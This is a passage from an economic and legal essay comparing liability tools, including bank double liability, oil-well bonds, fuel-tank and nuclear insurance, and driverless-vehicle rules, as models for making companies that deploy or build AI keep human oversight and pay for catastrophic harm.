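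This complicates the usual reading of the 5,907 liquidations. Voluntary and forced closures at national banks were similar, which suggests that many of the banks that closed by choice were weak, as White supposed. But if personal exposure influenced these closures only modestly, fear of double liability was probably not the main reason for them. The comparison is imperfect because state and national banks also followed different rules on capital and lending.

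Anderson and colleagues interpret the voluntary closures of California's state banks as orderly exits by managers who acted before it was too late. Presidents may well have known things about their borrowers that the accounts did not show. But some wealthy presidents may have taken fright and closed banks that would have survived. The two kinds of closure look the same from outside, because depositors get their money back either way and nobody learns whether the bank would have survived.

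*864. University Bank (Los Angeles, CA)*, an entry in a database that software compiled from old newspapers, describes how a run forced the bank to close on 20 June 1893. Its directors signed over personal property and real estate to the bank to reassure depositors, and it reopened about three weeks later. In February 1894 the bank decided to wind itself up, and it paid its depositors in full. The directors may have grown tired of risking their own property, which had been pledged to the bank for seven months.

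Early closures are good for depositors but can be bad for borrowers, who have to find another lender during a panic. Anderson and colleagues conclude that extended liability made individual banks safer but the economy more fragile, because credit contracted more sharply in downturns. The Panic of 1857 doesn't fit this pattern. Banks that had long been subject to double liability lost fewer deposits than other banks and increased their lending relative to them. Perhaps the milder rule reassured depositors without frightening bankers as much. The New England evidence on steam power doesn't contradict the California result, because it concerns investment before the Panic of 1873 rather than lending during a crisis.

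### Who should face the charge at an automated firm

The bankers in these studies were both managers and large shareholders, so their behaviour cannot show whether a law should now charge hired managers who own few shares or shareholders who manage nothing. Romano, Enriques and Macey argue in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* for charging shareholders, because the owners of the largest financial firms push managers to take excessive risks and the law should change what those owners want. This makes sense where a few shareholders can hire and fire the chief executive, but is less convincing where thousands of people hold a few shares each. Such dispersed ownership helped to end double liability at large banks.

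Charging the manager has a different weakness, because one person's wealth is small compared with the harm. The electricity company could save $5 million a year by dismissing its engineers, but this would raise the yearly risk of a blackout by one percentage point. Suppose its chief executive would receive 1% of the saving as a bonus, or $50,000 a year, and has $1 million that a court could take after a blackout. The dismissals would add $10,000 a year to her expected loss, so on average she would gain from them. But most people would mind an extra 1% chance each year of losing their house and savings more than a $10,000 expense. Personal liability can therefore deter a manager more than her expected loss suggests, whereas someone with small stakes in many companies has little reason to be frightened. The same fear could make her refuse safe and useful automation, much as some California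 bankers may have closed sound banks.

She could also weaken the deterrent by putting her savings out of reach, as the marriage laws did for New England's bankers, or by betting against her own company's shares. The reader of TheMoneyIllusion who brought up Lehman Brothers also claimed that most bank executives he knew had made trades to offset the risk of their deferred pay in shares.

The possibility of early exit carries over best to a firm run by its owner. If the electricity company's software began proposing dangerous switching operations, an owner-manager who heard about it could suspend automatic control before anything failed, and would have good reason to if her own house was at stake. Small shareholders would see the company's accounts, where the dismissals appear as lower costs. Large shareholders might look more closely. *Bank Risk and the Democratization of Stockholding* (2021)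 suggests that extra liability could have pushed big bank shareholders to look more closely, but notes that a lack of records on individual shareholders has largely prevented detailed studies of the early 1900s.

Even an owner-manager needs a warning and enough time to act on it. Overdue loans build up over months, but software can fail in an afternoon, and a company that has dismissed its engineers has lost the people most likely to notice near misses. Withdrawing the system also helps victims less than closing a bank helps depositors, because it prevents further harm but doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done. Several network operators who switched off the same software in the same week to prevent a blackout might cause one if they had too few engineers left to take over.

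## Bonds and compulsory insurance in other hazardous activities

Double liability ended decades ago, so the evidence on it comes from historical records. Bonds and compulsory insurance still apply to oil wells, petrol stations, cars and nuclear reactors, and some governments changed the rules recently enough for economists to track individual firms before and after the change.

The best evidence comes from Texas, where many oil and gas producers could do far more damage than they could pay for. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studies what happened when the state made all producers post bonds. Many small producers left the industry, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

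### Small oil producers in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement, because an open well can let oil and salt water into groundwater. Plugging earns the owner nothing, and a small company can avoid the cost by going out of business, leaving the state with what regulators call an orphan well.

An earlier version of the study, Boomhower's dissertation *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), counts 5,302 producers in Texas in 2001, most with less than $1 million in annual revenue. The small firms that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for almost all the orphan wells and 95% of the violations of field rules. Fines did little to deter them. In 2001 and 2002 the state collected only a third of the $5.2 million in penalties it imposed for oil and gas violations, usually because the company had closed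 and had no assets.

Texas had begun requiring bonds in 1991, but firms with a clean four-year record could pay $100 a year instead, and firms chose this option in three-quarters of licence renewals. A law passed in June 2001 abolished the option. From March 2002, each producer needed a bond when it next renewed its annual licence, although until 2004 it could instead pay a yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond's value. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first registered, so the rule could reach two similar firms almost a year apart for reasons unrelated to how they ran their wells. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price.

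The bonds were small, at $2 for each foot of well depth or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells. Nearly all producers bought their bonds from an insurer or bank, typically for 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, or $250 to $625 for a $25,000 bond. A producer with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay 10% to 15% or more and might have to put up collateral. At 10%, a $25,000 bond costs $2,500 a year, which some producers could not easily afford, since a fifth of them had annual revenue below about $27,000.

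The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, shows the share of producers that left the industry. Each year runs from March to February, and the figures cover firms that were producing before 1997.

| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
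| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The rule raised the exit rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points, after adjusting for trends and oil prices. A comparison with producers in Louisiana, which did not change its rule, gives an increase of 7.5 points. The exit rate then fell lower than in any of the four years before the rule, so some of the firms that left in 2002 would probably have closed soon anyway.

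According to the dissertation, the firms that left had committed 42% more violations of water-protection rules per well than the firms that stayed. For 22% of those that left, plugging all their wells would have cost more than two years' revenue, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed. Other operators took over about 88% of the departing firms' leases, the parcels of land on which they had the right to drill. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. The increase was larger for their better leases, from 3.9% to 12.8%.

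This is direct evidence that the rule selected against riskier firms. It cost them more each year than safer firms, and many of them left without first being bankrupted by a disaster. The wells worth running kept producing under new owners.

It is less clear how much the rule selected for careful firms and how much for wealthier ones. A surety looks at a firm's finances as well as its safety record, so a careful producer with little money might have paid as much for a bond as a careless one. The Midland Reporter-Telegram warned in 2002 that the rule could close thousands of honest "Mom and Pop operators". The firms that left tended to be poorer and more careless than the rest, but how many were poor without being careless cannot be determined from Boomhower's averages.

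Among the producers that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut output by about 5% when they came under the rule, with no measurable drop at renewal time in other years. Large producers did not cut back.

### Fewer abandoned wells

Before the rule, departing firms left about 0.08 orphan wells for each lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 afterwards. Giving more weight to firms with more leases, Boomhower finds that orphan wells fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest 80% of firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% and 33% respectively. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), which summarizes the study, reports no meaningful change in violations among large drillers. That supports the judgment-proof explanation, because large firms could already expect to pay for most of the damage they did.

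The dissertation also estimates how much of the improvement came from firms that stayed. Violations per well fell by 16% among those firms and by 19% among all firms. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the fall came from firms behaving better and only a little from bad firms leaving.

The fall in blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, also looks too large. They fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% compared with Louisiana. But in the dissertation's figures for 1990 to 2001, the small firms that produced a fifth of the output had only about 40% of the blowouts, so the total could not have halved even if those firms had stopped having blowouts altogether. Something else probably made large drillers safer at about the same time.

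The effect on orphan wells is surprisingly large, given that the bonds were much smaller than the harm. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage on average, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. A well of average depth needed a bond of only $6,600.

The explanation is probably that the bond roughly matched the cost of the precaution. The regulator also estimated that plugging a well cost $2 a foot, so a firm that abandoned its wells would forfeit about as much as it had saved. The firm could not gamble on keeping its bond either, because leaving a well open when it closes is certain to breach its duty, whereas skimping on safety may never lead to an accident.

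A bond for human oversight could work in the same way. The electricity company in the earlier example would gain $3 million a year on average by dismissing its engineers. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance each year of finding the control room empty, forfeiting a bond of more than $12 million would make the dismissals unprofitable. A bond against the blackout itself, which would cost $2 billion, would have to be far larger. The smaller bond works only if inspectors can check that the company is meeting its duty, and the company would have no reason to do more than that duty required.

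### Why bonds often fall short

Texas's bond formula for a single well came close to the regulator's estimate of the cost, but its flat bonds for groups of wells did not. When the state plugs a well itself, it often lacks records and may find junk in the hole. Boomhower takes $14,300 as the average cost of plugging a well and cleaning up the site, midway between two sources' figures of $5,600 and $23,000. The table applies that average to the bond amounts in the Texas rule.

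| Wells owned | Flat bond | Bond per well | Share of the state's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25,000 | $2,500 | 17% |
| 99 | $50,000 | $505 | 4% |
| 1,000 | $250,000 | $250 | 2% |

A discount for size makes some sense, since large firms fail less often and can pay for one bad well out of the profits from others. But a firm with 1,000 ageing wells may owe most of its clean-up costs just as its income runs out.

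Inflation also erodes bond requirements that lawmakers set in dollars and don't update. The US Bureau of Land Management has required bonds from natural gas producers on public land since the 1920s, according to the Hamilton Project. The minimum for a single lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, when the bureau adopted a rule raising it to $150,000. Prices rose roughly tenfold over that period. The bureau put the average cost of plugging a well and restoring the site at $71,000, so even the new minimum would cover only about two wells.

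Governments have a reason to let this happen, because a higher bond costs local firms money immediately, while the clean-up it would pay for may be decades away. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes a century of fossil-fuel companies trying to "dodge, delay, or abandon" their obligations and regulators trying to stop them. It warns that the move to renewable energy threatens the whole system. In 2002 Texas could push out weak producers because stronger ones wanted most of their leases. If demand for oil fell, many producers might close in the same few years, with nobody willing to take over their wells. Sureties could then face more claims than they had planned for, and double liability had the same weakness when many banks failed in the Depression.

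### Underground fuel tanks

Underground fuel tanks allow a comparison between insurance priced by risk and insurance sold for a flat fee. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring petrol stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, usually through cover of at least $1 million per incident. Many small stations could not have paid for a serious leak themselves.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide the cover. An owner typically paid about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and petrol taxes supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

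Private insurers' terms depended heavily on the condition of the tank. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) reports that one insurer's yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a very old single-walled one. In 1997 another insurer refused to cover a typical system of bare steel tanks from 1975. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, discounted at 5% a year, so even an owner unconcerned about groundwater had a financial reason to buy one.

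Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to protect old tanks against corrosion by 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

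That may overstate the effect of private insurance, because Michigan began with the most leaks and so had the most room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 leaks per 100 sites. On that basis, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect. However, only one state switched, so the study cannot rule out some other change specific to Michigan, and its very small margins of error do not account for that possibility.

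The share of sites still in use fell by almost the same amount in Michigan and Illinois, so Michigan did not improve by closing more sites. It may have closed or upgraded the most dangerous ones sooner. Michigan's closures came gradually from 1995, while many old sites in Illinois stayed open until the federal deadline and then shut all at once.

Owners with private insurance might also have concealed some leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt that concealment explains much. Owners had good reason to report, since failing to report a suspected leak could cost $11,000 a day and anyone buying the site would normally test the soil. However, nobody has reliable figures on concealed leaks.

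The study shows that pricing by risk works better than a flat fee when everyone is insured, but it cannot show whether insured owners took more care than they would have without insurance.

### Car insurance

With compulsory car insurance, researchers can compare insured drivers with uninsured ones, and the results are less encouraging. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many began requiring drivers to have insurance.

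Compulsory auto insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each one-point fall in that share led to about 2% more traffic deaths. They attribute this to moral hazard, since newly insured drivers may take less care or drive more.

If the laws caused more deaths by getting more people insured, deaths should have risen after states adopted them, but the direct estimates are mixed. The laws seem to have slightly reduced deaths over the whole period and slightly increased them in the years closest to each change, though neither result is statistically significant. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who remained uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the harm. This explanation could be right, but it makes the 2% figure less certain.

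Two other findings suggest that drivers respond to what they could lose. Some states adopted "no-fault" systems, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries and drivers are less able to sue each other. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these limits on liability increased road deaths by about 6%. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, finds that deaths were also higher where the law required drivers to buy more insurance.

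Car insurers set premiums by risk, using factors such as a driver's age and past accidents. But they traditionally could not observe whether the driver was looking at the road, while a tank insurer can easily check whether a tank has two walls. Human oversight involves both kinds of precaution, since an insurer can easily check that an engineer is on duty but not that the engineer is paying attention.

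Compulsory car insurance may still be worthwhile, because it pays injured people who might otherwise get nothing. Cohen and Dehejia do not weigh that benefit against the extra deaths.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear insurance combines compulsory cover with a charge that resembles a bank assessment. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the system, and Congress has extended it to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts for 2025.

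Each nuclear site must have $500 million of private insurance for harm to people and property outside the plant. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all the reactors in the system share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that the 95 reactors in the system would provide about $15 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge could raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that limit, and Congress would have to decide whether to help the remaining victims.

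If an accident caused $5.25 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors would split the remaining $4.75 billion, at $50 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $500 million even if the accident happened at another company's plant.

These payments are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them only after an accident. Like double liability, they let owners keep their money until a disaster. Unlike bank shareholders, who paid for the failure of their own bank, reactor owners pay for accidents at each other's reactors.

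The arrangement does little to punish the company responsible. The owner of one reactor that did $15.5 billion of damage would contribute at most $158 million, about 1% of the total. It would also lose a valuable plant, which is probably a stronger reason to be careful. The cap on liability further weakens the owner's incentive to be careful. The Act's supporters wanted the cap because investors might otherwise have avoided nuclear power.

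The shared charge might do more to make companies watch each other, since each could lose $158 million per reactor because of an accident at the country's worst-run plant. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. But they also feared tighter regulation and public hostility, so the institute's existence does not prove that the insurance system led to closer monitoring.

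### What one serious accident can show

Three Mile Island is still the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available, so the other reactor owners paid nothing. The system worked well as a way of compensating people. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned what they had not spent.

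The accident record provides very little evidence about whether the system made plants safer. If a country has had one serious accident in several decades, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it (the usual 95% range for a single random event). The effect of a law that halved the danger would be almost impossible to detect.

The plants also have no comparison group, because every American commercial power reactor falls under the Act and federal inspectors regulate all of them directly. If the plants are safe, the reason could be the federal inspectors, the insurers, the operators' own inspections or the engineering. Minor incidents are common enough to study, but a plant can have few minor incidents and still be vulnerable to a rare catastrophe.

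No one has tested whether reactor owners would pay the $15 billion. In a 2021 report to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the financial burden that larger retrospective premiums might impose. After a disaster, regulators could close similar reactors just as their owners had to pay the premiums. A similar system for AI would have the same problem, because an accident with one company's model could reduce the value of all its competitors.

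### Cyber insurance

Oil wells and fuel tanks fail in ways that insurers have seen thousands of times. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, ransomware and data breaches, is harder to get right and more like insuring AI.

Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers can act as regulators in such markets. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue that insurers can often do a regulator's job, and sometimes do it better. American car insurers, for example, fund crash tests. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), reply that insurers regulate much less than advocates of the idea suppose, because they often lack the information or the motive. In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used the record of cyber insurance to argue against relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe.

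Cyber insurers have trouble learning which precautions work. Attackers change their methods, so claims from five years ago are a poor guide to next year's. For a long time many insurers relied largely on questionnaires filled in by clients. After a breach, the client's lawyers often take charge of the investigation and discourage written reports, because people suing the client might obtain them. The insurer can then pay a claim without finding out exactly what went wrong.

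One flaw can also affect thousands of clients that run the same software. An insurer can cover the claims from a few bad fuel tanks because tanks in different towns leak at different times. Copies of a widely used program could all fail at once, so the insurer may limit its cover or exclude the largest disasters, which judgment-proof firms most need a reason to prevent.

Even so, cyber insurers have had some influence. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, they raised premiums, and many began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Like a double-walled tank, this is a precaution that an insurer can specify in the contract and check for. But clients may install it only where the insurer looks, and attackers can switch to other methods. Ben-Shahar and Logue's optimism is more justified for precautions of this kind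 than for a client's general competence at security, which is harder to observe and may matter more.

### What the successful schemes had in common

The Texas bonds and Michigan's tank insurance worked best where someone could observe the precaution, such as whether a well was plugged or a tank had a double wall. The private guarantors also had their own money at risk, so they had a reason to check. Administrators of the public tank funds could have asked the same questions about age and corrosion, but they had little to gain by charging a local petrol station more.

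In both cases the firm faced the cost early, without having to imagine a disaster. A Texas producer needed a bond to renew its licence, and a Michigan station owner with a rusty tank paid a higher premium the next year, whether or not the tank had leaked. The safer choice was also fairly cheap. A double-walled tank cost $3,000 more and saved $5,300 in premiums. If it had cost $30,000 more, that saving would have persuaded few owners to buy one.

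Enforcement was also simple, because a regulator could refuse to renew a licence if the firm had no bond. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, in a study of tank insurance summarised by the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy (2011), argue that confirming that a firm has insurance takes a regulator less work than confirming that it manages its risks properly. But this moves the harder job to the insurer. That helps if the insurer is better at the job than the regulator, as seems to have been the case with fuel tanks. If the insurer relies on questionnaires, its certificate is very weak evidence that the firm manages its risks properly.

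Finally, wells and tanks usually failed one at a time, and often enough for insurers to learn from the failures. A company that dismisses the people watching its software may meet the other conditions, since an insurer can count the engineers in a control room and their wages may be small compared with the premium. But the insurer would have few past disasters to help it estimate how much those engineers reduce the risk, and it might insure several companies that run the same software, which could fail at all of them at once.

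## Existing rules and proposals for autonomous systems

Lawmakers already apply bonds and compulsory insurance to driverless vehicles. For other AI systems, there are many proposals but very little law. Most would make the company that builds a model pay, although the company that uses it usually decides whether anyone monitors it.

### Driverless vehicles

Under section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, a manufacturer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages before it tests autonomous vehicles on public roads, and again before it offers them to the public. It can show this with insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. A self-insured manufacturer relies on its own money, so its owners stand to lose no more than they would without the requirement.

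The legislature set the $5 million figure in 2012, and prices have since risen by roughly two-fifths. The sum is also the same for any size of fleet, much like the flat bonds for Texas oil wells. It works out at $50,000 a car for a fleet of 100 and $2,500 a car for a fleet of 2,000. One bad accident can cost more than $5 million. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to settle with a pedestrian whom one of its cars dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, could afford that, but a start-up might not be able to.

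California regulates human oversight separately from insurance, by requiring a communication link between a driverless vehicle and a remote operator. Since 2021, German law has required a human "technical supervisor" who can switch an autonomous vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle's keeper must buy liability cover for the supervisor as well as for the vehicle. Germany also doubles its usual limits on strict liability when a vehicle drives itself, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage.

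Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, who do not have to prove that anybody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act does not cap compensation for injuries, but it caps compensation for property damage at the ordinary motor insurance limit of £1.2 million per accident. If the owner tampered with the software or skipped a safety-critical update, the insurer still has to pay other people, but it can reclaim the money from the owner.

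Requiring the insurer to pay first and then recover the money from the manufacturer helps victims, who would find it hard to sue a software company over one collision. It may also strengthen deterrence, because an insurer that handles hundreds of claims can notice that one manufacturer's cars keep making the same mistake. However, the manufacturer bears the loss only if it can afford to reimburse the insurer.

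The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 partly addresses that problem. The company that vouches for a self-driving system must be of good financial standing, and a vehicle without a responsible person on board will need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during journeys. The government has aimed to bring the main provisions into force in the second half of 2027.

### Compulsory AI insurance in Europe

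The European Parliament tried to extend this approach to AI in general. It cannot propose laws itself, but in October 2020 it adopted a draft regulation and asked the European Commission to put it forward. Anyone operating a high-risk AI system would have been strictly liable for the harm it caused and would have had to insure against that liability. The draft covered both "frontend" operators, who control how a system runs and benefit from it, and "backend" operators, who supply its data or continuing technical support. The electricity company that dismissed its engineers in the earlier example would have been a frontend operator, so it would have had to carry this insurance.

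However, the draft capped strict liability for each incident at only €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. If victims' claims together exceeded a cap, each victim would have received a proportionate share. Under these caps, dismissing the engineers would have added at most about €30,000 a year to the electricity company's expected claims, far less than the $5 million it saves.

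The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission promised to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance after five years, but it abandoned the directive in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement.

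The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It also ends countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot recover for damage to property used solely for business. After a blackout, a household might claim for an injury or a ruined freezer, but a factory could not claim for lost production. The household would claim against the manufacturer of the defective software, not against an electricity company that had merely dismissed its engineers. The directive does not require anyone to buy insurance.

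### American proposals and who would pay

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that developers of the most advanced models should carry liability insurance. He also supports punitive damages, beyond compensation for victims, after near misses. Trout wants an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophes. Friedman would make other developers pay what the responsible one cannot. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose raising money from outside investors. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, offered state legislatures a model bill in July 2026, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which would make developers strictly liable without requiring insurance.

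| Proposal | Who pays | For which harm | Up to what sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, in return for the developer's premiums | Harm the developer causes | Government would set a minimum |
| Near-miss damages | Developer | A catastrophe its practices nearly caused | Enough to reflect the risk it ran |
| Catastrophe-only mandate | Specialised insurer, ideally one that developers own jointly | Catastrophes | High policy limits |
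| Shared residual liability | Other leading developers | Catastrophic damages the responsible firm cannot pay | No stated cap |
| Catastrophe bonds | Outside investors, in return for yearly payments | Disasters defined in the contract | $350–500 million at first |
| Strict liability bill | Developers of the model | Mass casualties, over $1 billion of property damage or serious disruption of infrastructure | No cap on damages |

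### Insurance instead of hired auditors

Weil presents compulsory insurance as an alternative to a popular plan in which developers would hire private auditors licensed by the government. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in 2026 that allows up to five such auditors. Certification under the scheme would help a company in court but not shield it completely. A California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers a shield from tort liability, but it failed.

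Weil expects developers to choose the most lenient auditor, as issuers of securities shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Licensing the auditors would not solve this unless the government had the expertise to check their work, in which case it would need the auditors less. An insurer has a better reason to be accurate, because it pays claims if it underestimates the risk and loses customers if it overestimates it. The government would only need to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

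Supporters of private auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on electrical goods. But Weil points out that fire insurers backed it in its early decades, when they needed to know which wiring could cause fires in the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and this still works because the people who buy a faulty toaster are usually the ones it injures. An AI agent, however, may harm people who have bought nothing from its developer, such as someone whose network it hacks.

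The policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, so insurers would not need to write a new one for every model. Insurers would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a large training run or a decision to let the public download a model. Premiums could depend on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests, and where customers use the model. Insurers would charge more when the evidence was unclear, which Weil thinks would encourage developers to disclose more.

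This would work only if insurers could use the disclosed information to tell careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise, both would pay the extra charge, as under the blind pricing in the earlier table. Weil thinks a company that cannot afford its premium should slow down or change direction. That is right if the premium reflects danger, but less so if it mostly reflects how little the insurer knows. Insurers must also be willing to take part, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, finds them pulling back.

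The largest disasters would barely affect the premium, because an insurer cannot lose more than its own capital. Weil concedes this, calling the insurer itself judgment-proof against such losses. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep some public oversight of extreme risks. He also expects that precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing models during tests and monitoring agents, would make catastrophes less likely. This seems plausible where small and large accidents begin the same way and differ only in how far they spread, but a model that helped someone make a biological weapon might cause a catastrophe without any smaller accident first.

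Trout proposes an insurance mandate that would cover only catastrophes, not routine claims, and set high limits. It would bar developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer that is owned by one company and covers only that company. A captive's capital comes from its owner, so, like self-bonding by a coal mine, it would add little to the owner's exposure. Without captives, developers would have more reason to form the mutual he favours and inspect each other.

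A mutual insurer owned by AI developers might know far more about AI than an ordinary insurer. But it would have very few members, which makes it hard to spread a large loss. The members would also be competitors with secrets to protect, so they would probably be reluctant to let a rival's experts inspect their work.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes punitive damages to address the risk of catastrophes that would bankrupt any defendant. Courts could never collect the full damages after such a catastrophe, so he would have them make the developer pay earlier, when the same practices cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

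The following invented figures illustrate the calculation. A developer's testing methods carry a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay only $100 billion. The unpaid part is $900 billion, which amounts to $90 million a year on average. Suppose the same methods also have a 1% chance each year of causing a minor accident that victims can prove in court. Punitive damages of $9 billion for each minor accident would then cost the developer $90 million a year on average, so it would bear the whole risk. In symbols, the award is

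*q*(*H* − *A*)/*r*,

where *q* is the yearly chance of catastrophe, *H* the harm, *A* what the developer can pay, and *r* the yearly chance of a near miss that leads to an award.

A great advantage of this calculation is that the money exists when the court awards it. But no court knows the chance *q*, even roughly. If *q* were one in a million, the right award would be $90 million instead of $9 billion. A small developer could not pay $9 billion, so it would be judgment-proof against the near miss as well.

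American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, the $9 billion award would be 900 times that. In 1993, though, the Court upheld an award of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. A legislature that adopted Weil's idea would probably need to rely on that reasoning.

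A developer facing such awards would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. An injured outsider may notice an accident, but one that stays inside the company's own computers would probably become known only if somebody reported it.

### Making competitors pay

Under Friedman's scheme, a developer that causes a catastrophe would normally pay until its money ran out, and the other developers would cover the rest. If it did $400 billion of harm and could pay $100 billion, the others would owe $300 billion between them. A company assigned a tenth of that would owe $30 billion even if it had done nothing wrong. American states use a similar arrangement when an insurer fails. Friedman's scheme also resembles the retrospective premiums that nuclear operators pay, but it has no stated cap.

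The responsible company's owners lose the same $100 billion with or without the scheme. Any extra caution must therefore come from its competitors, who would have a reason to watch it. Friedman suggests they might agree on safety practices, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, or form mutuals as large American law firms have done. He would exempt them from competition law if they needed it.

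Pressure from competitors might work on companies that want to join the mutual or depend on the shared tools. It is less likely to work on a company determined to go its own way. A nuclear operator cannot run a plant without a licence, but Friedman's developers would have no power to shut down a rival.

His method of dividing the bill could also do more to share costs fairly than to encourage developers to take care. He proposes charging each developer according to its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These all measure size, so a developer that doubled the number of people watching its agents would owe as much as before, while one that sold fewer products would owe less. A better formula would include developers' safeguards, which someone would have to audit.

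Friedman also considers making the other firms pay before the responsible firm is ruined, because its failure might interrupt valuable safety work or send its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. The money could be a loan to the responsible firm. But if its shareholders kept a valuable stake, this would resemble a rescue at competitors' expense, and expecting such a rescue could make shareholders less cautious.

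### Catastrophe bonds are not forfeitable bonds

The word "bond" has two meanings here. A Texas oil producer that abandons a well forfeits its bond, and its guarantor tries to recover the money from the producer. A catastrophe bond works like insurance for the company that arranges it, because outside investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

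Under Reti and Weil's proposal, a developer would set up a separate legal entity, and investors would lend it money by buying a bond. The entity would hold the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

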